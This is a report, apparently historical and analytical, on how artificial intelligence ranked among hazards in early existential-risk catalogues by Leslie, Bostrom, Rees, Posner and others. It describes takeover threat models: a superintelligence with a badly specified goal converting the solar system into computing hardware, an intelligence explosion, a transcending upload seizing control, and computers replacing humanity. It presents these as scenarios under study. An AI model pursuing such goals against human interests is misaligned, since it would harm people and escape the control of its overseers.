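# Where artificial intelligence ranked among hazards in early existential-risk catalogues

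## What the early catalogues were and how to read a ranking from them

An existential risk is a threat that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. All-out nuclear war is the best-known candidate. Others include a plague built in a laboratory, a large asteroid, and machines far more intelligent than people. From the 1990s, a handful of philosophers and scientists wrote catalogues of such threats, works that list and compare several possible causes of human extinction or global catastrophe. Artificial intelligence (AI) was one entry among many, and by a familiar account it was a minor one that rose to the top only around the early 2010s. Checking that account against the catalogues is surprisingly hard because they don't make it easy to tell where AI ranked.

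### The five works

This report compares five catalogues dating from 1996 to 2008. Four are works that the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted in *The Future of Humanity*, a chapter in a 2009 handbook on the philosophy of technology. He complained that scholars had paid existential risks less attention than they deserved, and found only "three serious books and one major paper" on the subject from recent years.

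The earliest of the books is John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996). Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph, surveyed dangers ranging from disease to physics experiments and then considered them in light of the doomsday argument. *The end is nigh* (Leslie, 1996), an article published shortly before the book, sketches this argument. People alive today would be among a tiny, very early fraction of all humans if humanity lasts for millions of years, but their place in history would be ordinary if it dies out soon. Leslie took this as a reason to think extinction more likely than the dangers alone would suggest.

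Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) introduced the concept under that name and sorted the possible disasters into four classes. Martin Rees, a cosmologist, wrote the short book *Our Final Hour* (2003), published in Britain as *Our Final Century*. In an article the same year, *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, he conceded that cosmology might seem an odd vantage point for practical earthly problems, but argued that a cosmic perspective sharpened concern about them. In *Catastrophe* (2004), Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and law professor, used cost-benefit analysis to examine how society should respond to such dangers.

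The fifth catalogue, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008), was still in preparation when Bostrom made the count. Its 22 chapters are by many authors, most of them specialists in a single hazard or method.

An obvious drawback of letting Bostrom pick the sample is that it includes his own paper. The starting date was also chosen for convenience. Leslie's publisher called *The End of the World* the first comprehensive survey, but Beard and Bronson's *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (2023) says the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov got there first with *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979). The five works are still useful because later writers on the subject knew them and because they come from people in quite different professions.

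The five catalogues are not fully independent opinions. Bostrom's 2002 paper cites Leslie's book repeatedly. Rees wrote the foreword to the Oxford volume, Posner wrote one of its chapters, and its editors thank Leslie for interesting them in extreme risk many years earlier. When two of these authors agree about a hazard, it may be because one had read the other.

Bostrom also suspected a selection effect: people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them, which would make the books more alarming than a random sample of informed opinion. The effect on the order of the hazards is less clear, but the writers' backgrounds plausibly matter. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) traces the first wave of existential-risk studies to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to transcend their biological limits. Writers who came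 to the subject that way had already spent time thinking about superhuman machines, unlike most judges or astronomers.

### Existential and global catastrophic risk

Bostrom defined existential risk by sorting misfortunes by scope and intensity. A misfortune can affect one person, a locality or all of humankind. It is endurable if the victims can recover or cope, and terminal if it kills them or cripples them for good. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom wrote that such an event would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second condition includes outcomes that kill nobody, such as a world government that freezes all progress forever.

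Global catastrophic risks include all existential risks and many less severe ones. Bostrom and Cirkovic use the term loosely for anything that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. They count a disaster that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars and exclude one that kills 10,000 or costs 10 billion, but they don't set a threshold between the two.

The influenza pandemic of 1918–1919 clearly belongs to the wider class. Bostrom and Cirkovic give its death toll as at least 20 to 50 million people, and humanity recovered. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone would be existential. Whether a hazard is existential can depend on its scale. Bostrom judged that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be an existential disaster, but that an all-out war between the largest nuclear powers might be.

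The difference affects rankings because a hazard that could easily kill 50 million people but could hardly kill everyone belongs near the top of a list of global catastrophes and near the bottom of a list of extinction scenarios. The five authors did not all use the same cut-off. *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of Posner's book, describes the book's subject as risks that at their worst could end advanced civilisation, all of humanity or life on Earth. A hazard's rank on one list may therefore not be comparable with its rank on another.

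### The hazards

Besides causing blast, fire and fallout, a large nuclear war could throw enough soot into the atmosphere to block sunlight and cool the climate, an effect known as nuclear winter. Harvests might then fail even in countries that had not been bombed.

An engineered pathogen is a disease agent that people have altered or built and then release, on purpose or by accident. The worry is that someone could combine properties that rarely occur together in nature, such as the easy spread of influenza and the lethality of HIV. Both Bostrom's paper and the Oxford volume mention an Australian experiment in which researchers modified the mousepox virus, hoping to make pest animals infertile. The resulting strain killed even vaccinated mice.

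Molecular nanotechnology is a hypothetical form of manufacturing in which tiny machines place atoms or molecules precisely and can copy themselves. The engineer K. Eric Drexler first described it in detail. An attacker could use it to make cheap, novel weapons. Self-copying machines could also escape by accident and consume the biosphere, a scenario called grey goo.

Physics disasters are hypothetical accidents in particle accelerators, which smash particles together at high energy. In one version, a collision creates a strangelet, a speck of matter containing particles called strange quarks. If the speck were stable and negatively charged, it would draw in nearby atomic nuclei, convert them into more of itself and keep growing. Parson writes that the Earth would end up as a sphere about 100 metres across, and notes that experts think each of the required conditions highly unlikely. In another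 version, the collision disturbs empty space. Leslie compared the field that fills space to a ball trapped in a hollow, which a hard enough shove would send downhill. The change would spread outwards at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything in its path.

A particle accelerator disaster is probably impossible. The usual reason given is that cosmic rays have been producing more violent collisions for billions of years without harm. Bostrom and Cirkovic justify listing it anyway by comparing it to a cave that may or may not contain a lion. If the cave is empty, there is no objective danger, but a person who doesn't know that has good reason to stay out.

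Superintelligence means a machine or other mind that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The danger is that its makers might choose its goals badly or specify them carelessly, and it would then pursue them too skillfully for anyone to stop it. Bostrom expected superintelligence to follow quickly once AI matched the human mind in general reasoning. One way this could happen is an intelligence explosion, in which a capable machine improves its own design and each version builds a better one.

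When all five works appeared, nuclear weapons and early genetic engineering already existed, but molecular nanotechnology and superintelligence did not. An author who ranked either of the latter above nuclear war was comparing a forecast technology with existing weapons.

### Four ways to measure a hazard's standing

The comparison uses four measures: a hazard's rank in the author's ordering, the space it receives in pages or words, the probability the author gives it, and the action the author proposed to take about it. A hazard can place high on one measure and very low on another. Here is an invented catalogue with three entries.

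| Hazard | Rank | Pages | Probability this century | Proposed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1 | 40 | 6% | Continue arms-control talks |
| Superintelligence | 2 | 4 | 4% | Further study |
| Asteroid impact | 3 | 15 | 0.01% | Pay for a telescope survey now |

Whether AI is a major hazard in this imaginary book depends on the measure. It comes close behind nuclear war in rank and probability but gets the fewest pages, far fewer than an asteroid impact that the author thinks is 400 times less likely. The asteroid ranks last, yet it is the only hazard with a proposal that a government could put in next year's budget.

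A hazard's rank also depends on how the catalogue divides the hazards. Suppose the same author had split nuclear war into deliberate war at 3.5% and accidental war at 2.5%. Superintelligence would then rank first, although the author's estimate for it had not changed. A ranking also needs a stated basis. Bostrom ordered one group of scenarios by how likely each was to cause extinction, but warned the order was rough and meant more as a starting point for discussion than as a firm assertion. Other catalogues have no explicit order, so a reader has to infer one from remarks in the text.

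Even a numbered list means little if its entries are vague. Bostrom and Cirkovic complain about a World Economic Forum survey in which one risk was that obesity, diabetes and heart disease would "become widespread" in rich countries, although by most standards they were already widespread there.

Page count is the easiest measure to compare and probably the weakest evidence of concern. A familiar hazard comes with decades of literature on treaties, accidents and casualty estimates to summarise, while a speculative one may take only three pages because there is little to say about it. Bostrom and Cirkovic tell readers not to treat page counts as a measure of how seriously they take a risk. They admit that their selection leans towards smaller risks that scientists have studied more, and they included some chapters because it is useful to learn that a risk is small. They also say that large-scale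 conventional war deserved a chapter but did not get one.

A hazard may also get little space because it is already familiar. Bostrom gives policies for preventing nuclear war only two sentences in his 2002 paper, explaining that the priority is well recognised and that he has nothing to add to the vast literature. Judging the topic's importance by word count would give almost the reverse of his view. Rees's book presents a different difficulty. Several of its chapters follow themes, such as "terror and error" or the slowing down of science, so one hazard may appear in several places.

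Stated probabilities are hard to compare because they often cover different periods and different events. Leslie's estimate covers the next five centuries, while Rees's covers the twenty-first century. An author may also give only a combined figure for all hazards, which doesn't show how much of the risk comes from AI. The evidence also varies in quality. Astronomers can count craters and track objects in space to estimate the risk from asteroids, but Bostrom and Cirkovic accept that any estimate for a bioterrorist attack, let alone a superintelligence, must rely heavily on analogy and subjective judgement. They still think it a mistake to study only the risks with good statistics, since that would leave out many of the largest.

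The action an author recommends shows what the author thought worth doing, which depends on cost and feasibility as well as on danger. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that some of the lesser existential risks are fairly cheap to counter, and suggested spending more on mapping asteroids. The Oxford editors make the same point with the ozone layer, a smaller problem that deserved priority because the remedy was cheap and easy. An author may also think a hazard enormous but propose very little, because nobody yet knows what would help.

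## Lists published before 2002, above all John Leslie's of 1996

In *The End of the World*, Leslie grouped hazards rather than ranking them by how dangerous he thought they were. He separated risks that people already recognised from ones they often overlooked, then divided the overlooked ones into natural and man-made. Ronald Bracewell, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, gave the full list in his review of the book, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (Times Higher Education, 1996). A slightly shortened version follows.

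| | Already well recognised | Often unrecognised: natural | Often unrecognised: man-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuclear war | Volcanic eruptions | Unwillingness to rear children |
| 2 | Biological warfare | Asteroid and comet impacts | Genetic engineering |
| 3 | Chemical warfare | Ice age caused by an interstellar cloud | Nanotechnology |
| 4 | Loss of the ozone layer | Nearby supernova | Computers |
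| 5 | Greenhouse effect | Other huge explosions in space | Some other technology that people had come to depend on |
| 6 | Pollution | Unpredictable breakdown of a complex system | A new big bang made in a laboratory |
| 7 | Disease | Something unknown | A phase transition that destroys everything |
| 8 | | | Extraterrestrials |
| 9 | | | Something unknown |

Leslie added risks from philosophy. One was negative utilitarianism, the view that preventing suffering matters most, which might favour a world with nobody left to suffer. Another was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by acting selfishly although all would do better by cooperating.

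Computers are fourth among the nine man-made hazards and eighteenth of 23 counting down all three columns, behind volcanoes and supernovae. The numbers seem to be little more than labels, so the low position doesn't necessarily make AI a minor entry. Unwillingness to rear children comes before genetic engineering, and hostile extraterrestrials are listed as man-made. Chemical warfare is third in the first column, yet Leslie left it out when he went through the dangers in his February 1996 article, a month before the book was due. The article also puts physics accidents before genetic engineering, nanotechnology and computers, while the book puts them after all three. John Reilly, whose 1998 review appears on *The Long View*, complained that Leslie had piled on the scenarios "without much attention to order or plausibility".

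The space Leslie gave each hazard is a slightly better guide. He described the hazards in two chapters, "War, Pollution, Disease" and "Other Dangers". The first apparently covered the familiar hazards and the second covered everything else. Bostrom cites page 26 of the book for the world's plutonium stocks and page 81 for asteroid impacts. If the second chapter starts at about page 81, the seven familiar hazards took up some 55 pages, or about eight each. At that length, the 16 unfamiliar hazards would have filled nearly 130 pages, which seems too many for a 310-page book with five more chapters to come. So computers probably got less space than nuclear war, although a chapter average is poor evidence about any single entry.

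The February article is short enough to count word by word, and the order there is quite different.

| Hazard | Words, roughly | When it could happen, according to the article |
|---|---|---|
| Physics accidents | 240 | Vacuum collapse: perhaps within two centuries |
| Computers | 110 | Failures: already possible. Machines overtaking people: perhaps in the coming century |
| Biological warfare | 60 | Already possible |
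| Grey goo | 55 | In two or three centuries |
| Nuclear war | 45 | Already possible |

Nuclear war comes last, although Leslie discusses it first and thought the risk of an accidental war might be higher than ever. He could deal with it quickly because his readers knew what a nuclear war was. Physics accidents needed far more explanation, and Leslie also had to answer the usual reassurance that cosmic rays would already have caused any such disaster. He suggested that the rays might make only tiny lumps of quark matter high in the atmosphere, which might decay before touching enough ordinary matter to grow. Computers get more words than biological warfare, which suggests that Leslie did not add them as an afterthought, but the length may again reflect how unfamiliar the subject was.

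Hardly anyone who described Leslie's book singled out computers, so a reader who knew it only from reviews could easily have missed that it included AI. The publisher's description names deadly diseases and high-energy physics experiments. Bracewell copied the computer entry with the rest of the list, but wrote at length about pollution and population growth. Reilly found vacuum collapse the most intriguing of the technological dangers and didn't mention computers.

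### Three dangers under one heading

Leslie's entry on computers combines three dangers, and only one of them is about AI in the sense that matters for this comparison.

First, computers control nuclear weapons, to a degree that governments keep secret. This is a way for a nuclear war to start, so another author could have listed it under nuclear war without changing the substance, and the computer entry would have been shorter.

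The second danger is a catastrophic breakdown of the information systems on which societies increasingly depend. An ordinary programming mistake would be enough to cause one, so the machine need not be intelligent. The danger is more plausible when the software is less capable.

Only the third involves machines that think. Leslie reported that AI researchers often expected computers to overtake humans during the coming century. Several thought it might then be good for computers to replace everyone, because the machines could be smarter, happier and longer-lived. At least one expert had announced that he was working towards this, and Leslie added that the computers might soon do so too. Leslie doubted that computers would ever be conscious, and so doubted that they could have lives worth living.

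This differs from the danger Bostrom described six years later, in which the makers of a superintelligence give it the wrong goals by mistake. In most of Leslie's passage, people make a mistake about values. They decide that replacing humanity would be an improvement and knowingly set out to do it. The computers pursue the end of humanity on their own account only in the last remark, and Leslie doesn't say why they would want to.

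About 70 of the passage's 110 words concern overtaking and replacement, and each of the other two dangers gets one 11-word sentence, so by length the entry is mainly about AI. But Smith (1998), in *John Leslie, The End Of The World*, records that Leslie answered one criticism by defending the more mundane part, quoting a press report from September 1996. According to the report, the most extreme forecasts were that 45,000 mainframe computers would crash and paralyse whole societies, and preventing this might cost around 600 billion dollars. The US Defense Department had warned that it might be unable to respond to military threats and that some weapon systems could run out of control.

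This was the year-2000 problem. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so engineers feared that the programs would treat 2000 as 1900 and fail. The report covers both the breakdown of information systems and the loss of control over weapons, but not thinking machines. The problem was sensible evidence for defending the entry in the late 1990s, because governments were spending money on it and anyone could check the outcome within a few years. Nothing resembling the extreme forecasts happened on 1 January 2000. That counts against one version of the breakdown danger but has no bearing on whether machines might one day replace people.

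When Leslie listed the possible threats again in the summary of *Risking human extinction* (Leslie, 1999), he described the danger from computers as that of "replacing humans entirely, as some people think would be desirable". He dropped weapons control and system failures. The summary is only one paragraph long, so this is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, but it does suggest that he would choose replacement if he could mention only one danger from computers. Computers stayed in the same place in the list, after genetic engineering and nanotechnology and before the physics experiments.

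### "The main threat in the near future"

One sentence in the February 1996 article seems to rank computers far higher than anything in the book does. After describing grey goo and saying it was probably two or three centuries away, Leslie wrote that full-sized computers pose "the main threat in the near future". Quoted by itself, this puts computers above every other hazard, including nuclear war, six years before Bostrom's paper.

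Leslie almost certainly didn't mean that. The full sentence contrasts full-sized computers with "highly miniaturised" ones, and the only miniaturised computers in the article are inside nanomachines. A couple of sentences earlier, he had explained that nanomachines could copy themselves because they carried such computers. So he was comparing two dangers that both involve computing, and he considered full-sized computers the more pressing one.

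The rest of the article supports this reading. Leslie covers war, pollution, the climate and disease before turning to "more exotic dangers", which include supernovae, physics accidents, nanotechnology and computers. Near the end, as examples of how humanity might soon die out, he names nuclear warfare and the loss of the ozone layer, and leaves the rest as "some other disaster". It would be strange to omit computers there if he had just called them the greatest hazard of all. Also, the first threat he attributes to full-sized computers is that they control nuclear weapons, so ranking computers above nuclear war would mean ranking one cause of nuclear war above nuclear war as a whole.

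The strongest objection to this reading is that Leslie wrote "the main threat" without qualification, when a careful philosopher could easily have added "from computers". But this was a newspaper article, and the preceding sentence makes that limit clear enough.

The passage does contain evidence about timing. Leslie reported that AI researchers commonly expected machines to overtake people within a century, while grey goo would take two or three. Some physicists thought the energies needed for a vacuum disaster would be attainable during the next two centuries. Of the speculative technologies that Leslie dates, machines that overtake people come first. This supports AI's standing in 1996, but much less than the quotation suggests.

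### The doomsday argument and Leslie's overall figure

Leslie's estimates of extinction risk combine all hazards. He started from about 5% over the next five centuries, a figure he called a "guesstimate" based on the dangers themselves, and then raised it because of the doomsday argument. The cosmologist Brandon Carter had devised this argument about twelve years earlier, and the astrophysicist Richard Gott later found it independently. It depends only on how early in human history a person is alive, not on any facts about bombs, germs or computers.

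A lottery shows how it works. Reilly describes a case in which you think it 98% likely that 1,000 people have entered a lottery and only 2% likely that ten have. Your ticket then comes out within the first three draws. With ten tickets the chance of that is three in ten, and with 1,000 it is three in 1,000. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies each starting probability by the chance of seeing that evidence:

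- Ten tickets: 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006
- 1,000 tickets: 0.98 × 0.003 = 0.00294

The first number is 67% of the total. The probability that the lottery is small has risen from 2% to 67% because an early draw would be much more likely in a small lottery than in a large one.

Being born early in human history is supposed to be like having one's ticket come out early. According to the article, roughly one in ten of all humans who have ever lived are alive today. If humanity lasted for many more centuries, perhaps only one in 10,000 of all humans would have lived when we did. These numbers can go through the same steps, beginning with Leslie's 5%:

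- Extinction soon: 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005
- Long survival: 0.95 × 0.0001 = 0.000095

The probability of extinction soon is now about 98%. This crude calculation allows for only two possible futures, but it shows roughly how powerful the argument is if one accepts it without reservations.

Leslie had reservations, and his published figures were far lower. In the February article he raised his estimate from 5% to 40%. Bostrom reports that the book gives a 30% chance that humanity fails to survive the next five centuries. Bracewell cites the same estimate, quoting Leslie as inclined to think the probability of avoiding extinction "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 per cent". Leslie confirmed to Smith in private correspondence that his figure was 5% before the doomsday argument and 30% after it, and said it was no higher because the universe might be significantly indeterministic.

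This matters because a lottery urn already contains a fixed number of tickets when the draw begins. If the future is open, there may not yet be a fixed number of people who will ever live, and the comparison becomes weaker, though how much weaker is a matter of judgement. The same author, using the same argument, published a figure of 40% in February and 30% in a book due out in March, so neither number deserves much weight as a measurement.

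Many philosophers reject the argument. A review in the London Review of Books, *Apocalypse not just now*, treats it as a case study in "probabilistic illusion" that rests on hidden assumptions. In *Doom soon?*, Tännsjö (1997) sympathised with the book's main thrust but did not find the argument convincing. Bostrom allowed that it may be sound in theory, but held that the actual human case does not meet some of the conditions for applying it. The philosopher Antony Flew, however, found it "manifestly valid" in a review that Smith quotes.

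A common objection is that an ancient Roman could have reasoned the same way and would have been wrong. According to Reilly, Leslie replied that the Roman would indeed have been in an unlikely position, and that unlikely things sometimes happen. He also thought the population explosion of the past two centuries had made the inference much stronger for people living now. In *The risk that humans will soon be extinct* (Leslie, 2010), he accepted that people disagreed about how to apply the underlying principle, but still thought humanity's chances of colonising the galaxy could not be high.

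Whether the doomsday argument is sound hardly affects AI's ranking. Being alive this early is equally surprising whether a virus or a machine kills the last human in 2300, so the argument raises the total risk without changing how it divides among the hazards. If nuclear war accounted for half of Leslie's 5%, it would also account for half of his 30%. Replacement by machines is a partial exception. If conscious machines count alongside humans, a future full of them is not one with few observers, so the argument doesn't make it more likely.

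Readers also cannot work out a figure for computers from the total, because Leslie did not build his 5% out of estimates for each hazard. Bracewell complained that Leslie had declined to combine the separate risks mathematically, on the grounds that the total could not exceed 100%, and had simply told readers what he felt inclined to say. Bracewell pointed out that an actuary can easily combine several risks of death into a year-by-year probability without passing 100%. His complaint seems fair. The figures of 5, 30 and 40% show that Leslie took extinction seriously, but not whether he feared computers more than asteroids.

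Leslie's proposals don't settle the question either. The article recommends no particular measure against any hazard. Reilly read the book as arguing that people should respond more vigorously to threats they would otherwise dismiss as speculative. He writes that a decision to preserve humanity might involve restraint in nuclear war, economic changes to limit greenhouse warming, and demographic policy. Leslie had noted that at Germany's birth rate the human race would be extinct by 2400. Judging by this, the falling birth rate at the top of his man-made column came closer to being treated as a policy question than computers did.

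### Asimov's classes of catastrophe

Others had listed computers or machines among possible catastrophes before Leslie. Beard and Torres trace the idea of a disaster caused by autonomous machines to Samuel Butler's 1863 essay *Darwin Amongst the Machines*.

In *A choice of catastrophes* (1979), Asimov sorted disasters by how much they would destroy. According to Kirkus Reviews, his first class consists of changes to the universe that would make life impossible anywhere. The second covers threats to the solar system and the third threats to the Earth. The fourth would destroy the human race, and the fifth would destroy civilisation but leave a few survivors. This order is nearly the reverse of a ranking by urgency. The contraction of the universe, which Asimov expected, belongs in the first class even though it lies trillions of years in the future. The publisher's description lists technology,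 nuclear warfare and pollution as the most imminent disasters.

Superintelligence could belong to either of two classes in this scheme. A reader's summary on LibraryThing describes the fourth class as covering competition with other life forms and "conflicts of intelligence with other species". The fifth is humanity's capacity to engineer its own destruction. Machines that replaced humanity would fit the fourth class because of their effect and the fifth because of their origin. Although Asimov had made his name with stories about robots, the publisher's short list of imminent dangers names nuclear war and pollution separately and includes computers, at best, under the general word "technology".

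Leslie presented the danger from computers as a separate problem more clearly than Asimov did. He gave computers their own entry, next to genetic engineering and nanotechnology, in a group of hazards that he thought people were overlooking.

### Joy's three technologies

In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the same three technologies to the attention of a much larger audience. His *Wired* article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" warned about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and under robotics it included machines more intelligent than people. Kurzweil (2000), an inventor and prominent optimist about AI, wrote in a rebuttal that Joy's warnings were not entirely new but attracted considerable attention because of Joy's credibility.

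Joy chose his three technologies because they shared the potential to copy themselves, so his article is not a catalogue in the way that Leslie's book is. An engineered germ can multiply, and perhaps a nanomachine or a robot could too, but a nuclear bomb or an asteroid can't. Joy's omission of nuclear war therefore doesn't show that he thought it less dangerous than AI. It is fair to say, though, that he put AI on a level with engineered organisms and nanotechnology.

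Self-replication is a slightly awkward reason for including AI. Grey goo would do little damage if the machines couldn't copy themselves, but replication matters less for a superintelligence, since a single machine with badly chosen goals and enough power might be enough to cause disaster. Joy's grouping made AI look like one more thing that might spread out of control, and so gave less prominence to what is unusual about it, which is that it might be able to plan.

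Joy was much more definite than Leslie about what to do. According to Beard and Torres, he wanted "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" by restricting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Within four years, AI had gone from having no proposal attached to it to being one of three fields that a well-known technologist wanted people to give up. But Joy made the same demand for all three, so his proposal doesn't rank AI above the other two.

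Much of the argument that followed was about whether people could give up the technologies. Kurzweil thought the developments inevitable and preferred ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Another reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, called Joy's ideas about relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring people who had already thought deeply about these technologies. It also expressed respect for his courage in making his fears public.

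John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who wrote about the social side of technology, objected to the forecasting itself. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, they recalled that futurists in the 1950s had predicted a miniature nuclear power plant in every home when industrial generators were barely past the design stage. Pessimists of the same period expected a nuclear apocalypse. In a second reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they accepted that self-replication raised serious problems but argued that tunnel vision made the technological path ahead seem unavoidable. Their point also applies to much of Leslie's list, since he took the prospect of computers overtaking people largely from the expectations of AI researchers. It is a good reason to distrust the dates but helps less in ranking hazards, because genetic engineering and nanotechnology had overconfident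 forecasters too.

Both men had some influence on the next catalogue, Bostrom's 2002 paper. Bostrom referred readers to the first two chapters of Leslie's "excellent book" for more detail on several scenarios, and mentioned the controversy over Joy's article in the same note. He also thanked Leslie for comments on the paper and Joy for discussions.

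## Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper

*Existential Risks* lists eleven ways intelligent life could die out suddenly, ordered roughly from most to least probable, and puts "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth. Leslie, by contrast, never said which of his hazards was most likely to end the human race. Bostrom's ranking counts against the claim that AI began as a minor entry, although he gave the hazard only four sentences in that list.

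Bostrom published the paper in March 2002, while he was in Yale's philosophy department. It grew out of a talk he gave in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Drexler chaired. Bostrom announced the draft on the institute's website in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, where he wondered whether it might become a Foresight white paper and said that destructive uses of nanotechnology received "particular attention". That audience may help explain why so much of the paper is about nanotechnology.

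Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper":

- In a bang, Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, whether by accident or on purpose.
- In a crunch, human life goes on but never develops into "posthumanity", his word for a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives.
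- In a shriek, a posthuman world does arrive, but it is an extremely narrow version of what was possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation slowly evolves until the things people value have almost or entirely disappeared.

Only the bangs would look like disasters to everyone. If people lived comfortably for another million years without ever enhancing themselves, that would count as a crunch, though a reader who doesn't want a posthuman future might call it a success. Bostrom later offered an "improved classification" in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013).

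### The eleven bangs

The table gives the bangs in Bostrom's order, with the number of words in the body of each entry.

| Rank | Bang | Words | Rank by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | 337 | 1 |
| 2 | Nuclear holocaust | 152 | 8 |
| 3 | Humanity lives in a simulation and it gets shut down | 200 | 6 |
| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | 89 | 9 |
| 5 | Genetically engineered biological agent | 213 | 5 |
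| 6 | Accidental misuse of nanotechnology (grey goo) | 260 | 3 |
| 7 | Something unforeseen | 222 | 4 |
| 8 | Physics disasters | 276 | 2 |
| 9 | Naturally occurring disease | 57 | 11 |
| 10 | Asteroid or comet impact | 172 | 7 |
| 11 | Runaway global warming | 64 | 10 |

Bostrom meant the order only as a rough basis for discussion, so a difference of one place, such as that between superintelligence and engineered pathogens, means very little. The gap between superintelligence and asteroids is less likely to be due to the roughness of the ranking, since Bostrom called the asteroid risk "real but very small". The ranking also doesn't show how much more probable one hazard is than another. Superintelligence could be nearly as probable as nuclear war, or a tenth as probable, and the order would be the same.

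The third-place entry is the possibility that we live in a simulation and that whoever is running it switches it off. Bostrom had argued in another paper that future civilisations may have enough computing power to run huge numbers of detailed simulations of their ancestors. If they did, almost all minds like ours would be simulated. He admitted that listing this next to nuclear war might seem frivolous, but thought it would be dishonest to leave it out unless someone refuted the argument.

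Leslie's list does not include the simulation. To compare the two lists, it makes sense to remove that entry from Bostrom's and merge his two nanotechnology entries, which leaves superintelligence third of nine, behind nanotechnology and nuclear war. Bostrom also excluded several hazards as too unlikely to cause a terminal disaster, including supernovae, supervolcanoes and air pollution, all three of which come before computers in Leslie's list.

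The superintelligence entry is the ninth longest of eleven, with about 4% of the words. The entry on deliberate misuse of nanotechnology is nearly four times as long, and the one on engineered pathogens is more than twice as long. But an entry's length is a poor guide to its rank throughout the list. Nuclear war ranks second but has the eighth-longest entry. Physics disasters have the second-longest, although Bostrom thought they seemed impossible under the best current theories.

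The long entries are long mostly because Bostrom makes arguments in them. In the nanotechnology entry, he explained why a destructive machine would probably be easier to build than a defence against it, and why rival states might each have reason to strike first. In the entry on physics disasters, he discussed the reassuring argument from cosmic rays and a possible gap in it. In the superintelligence entry, he answered no objections and assumed that the machine's "enormous intellectual advantage" would give it the power to destroy humanity, an assumption a sceptic would question first.

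Bostrom cited eight works in the 89-word entry, more than in any other. Seven support the phrase "superintelligent entity" and, judging by their titles, mostly concern whether and when such a machine might exist. He seems to have kept the entry short because he could refer readers to other works, not because he thought the danger was small.

### The machine with a mathematical problem

In Bostrom's example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. The machine turns the solar system into an enormous computer to find the answer, which kills the person who asked.

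Bostrom described the mistake as raising a subgoal to the status of a supergoal. An agent pursues a supergoal for its own sake and a subgoal only as a means. A mathematician wants a proof for some further reason, perhaps to understand prime numbers or to win a prize, and would give it up at once if finding it would kill everyone. If programmers make the proof itself a machine's supergoal, the machine lacks the mathematician's other reasons. More computing power would improve its chances of finding a proof, and the solar system contains a great deal of matter that could become computing hardware. Even without hostility towards anyone, the machine could use the matter in people's bodies, because nothing in its goals counts against doing so.

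The eighth citation, for this example, leads to *Friendly AI 0.9*, a draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The draft began circulating among transhumanists on 18 April 2001, the month of Bostrom's talk. The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), followed in June and includes the same scenario under the name "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", after a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Its version history mentions no substantial change to that part after the draft, so Bostrom had probably read much the same text. The idea may be older. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says it possibly came from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. People have since made the request of real AI systems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous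 problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the hypothesis in November 2026.

In the work Bostrom cited, Yudkowsky was fairly relaxed about this accident. He saw two ways it could happen. The machine might have good supergoals but fail to foresee that its plan would kill the people it was supposed to serve. Yudkowsky expected such errors to become rarer as the machine became more intelligent, and to show up first as harmless mistakes in the laboratory. Alternatively, as in Bostrom's example, the builders might make the proof the machine's supergoal. Yudkowsky thought this would take "sheer gibbering stupidity", although he added that people who worried about controlling AI often proposed subtler versions of the same mistake.

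Yudkowsky was more worried about the general case. Extra computing power or physical capability would help with a very wide range of goals, so a machine with almost any of those goals might convert the solar system for even a tiny gain, unless its goals also gave it a reason to leave the solar system alone. He gave this as the main reason to make sure that the first superintelligence was a Friendly AI, his term for an AI whose goals are built to match human values. Bostrom's one example doesn't convey this, and could easily leave the impression that the danger comes from giving a machine mathematical problems.

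Bostrom relied on Yudkowsky for how the disaster might happen, and Yudkowsky in turn cited Bostrom's ranking of it among other disasters. He told his readers that badly programmed superintelligence was "number four out of eleven" on a list "sorted by probability", but left out Bostrom's warning that the order was rough. Because they drew on each other's work, their agreement that AI belonged near the top is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

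### Superintelligence among the shrieks

Fourth place covers only extinction. Bostrom described three shrieks as well, and superintelligence has a part in all of them.

The first is a takeover by a "transcending upload". An upload is a human mind transferred to a computer by copying the workings of the brain. It could run faster than the original, use more hardware and set off an intelligence explosion by improving its own design. If the explosion were sudden, one upload could reach superhuman intelligence while everybody else was still at roughly human level. It might then prevent others from uploading, and the future would reflect the preferences of one selfish individual. This is the paper's fullest account of an intelligence explosion, but it is debatable whether it counts as an AI scenario, because it starts from a human mind and Bostrom supposes that uploads arrive before human-level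 AI.

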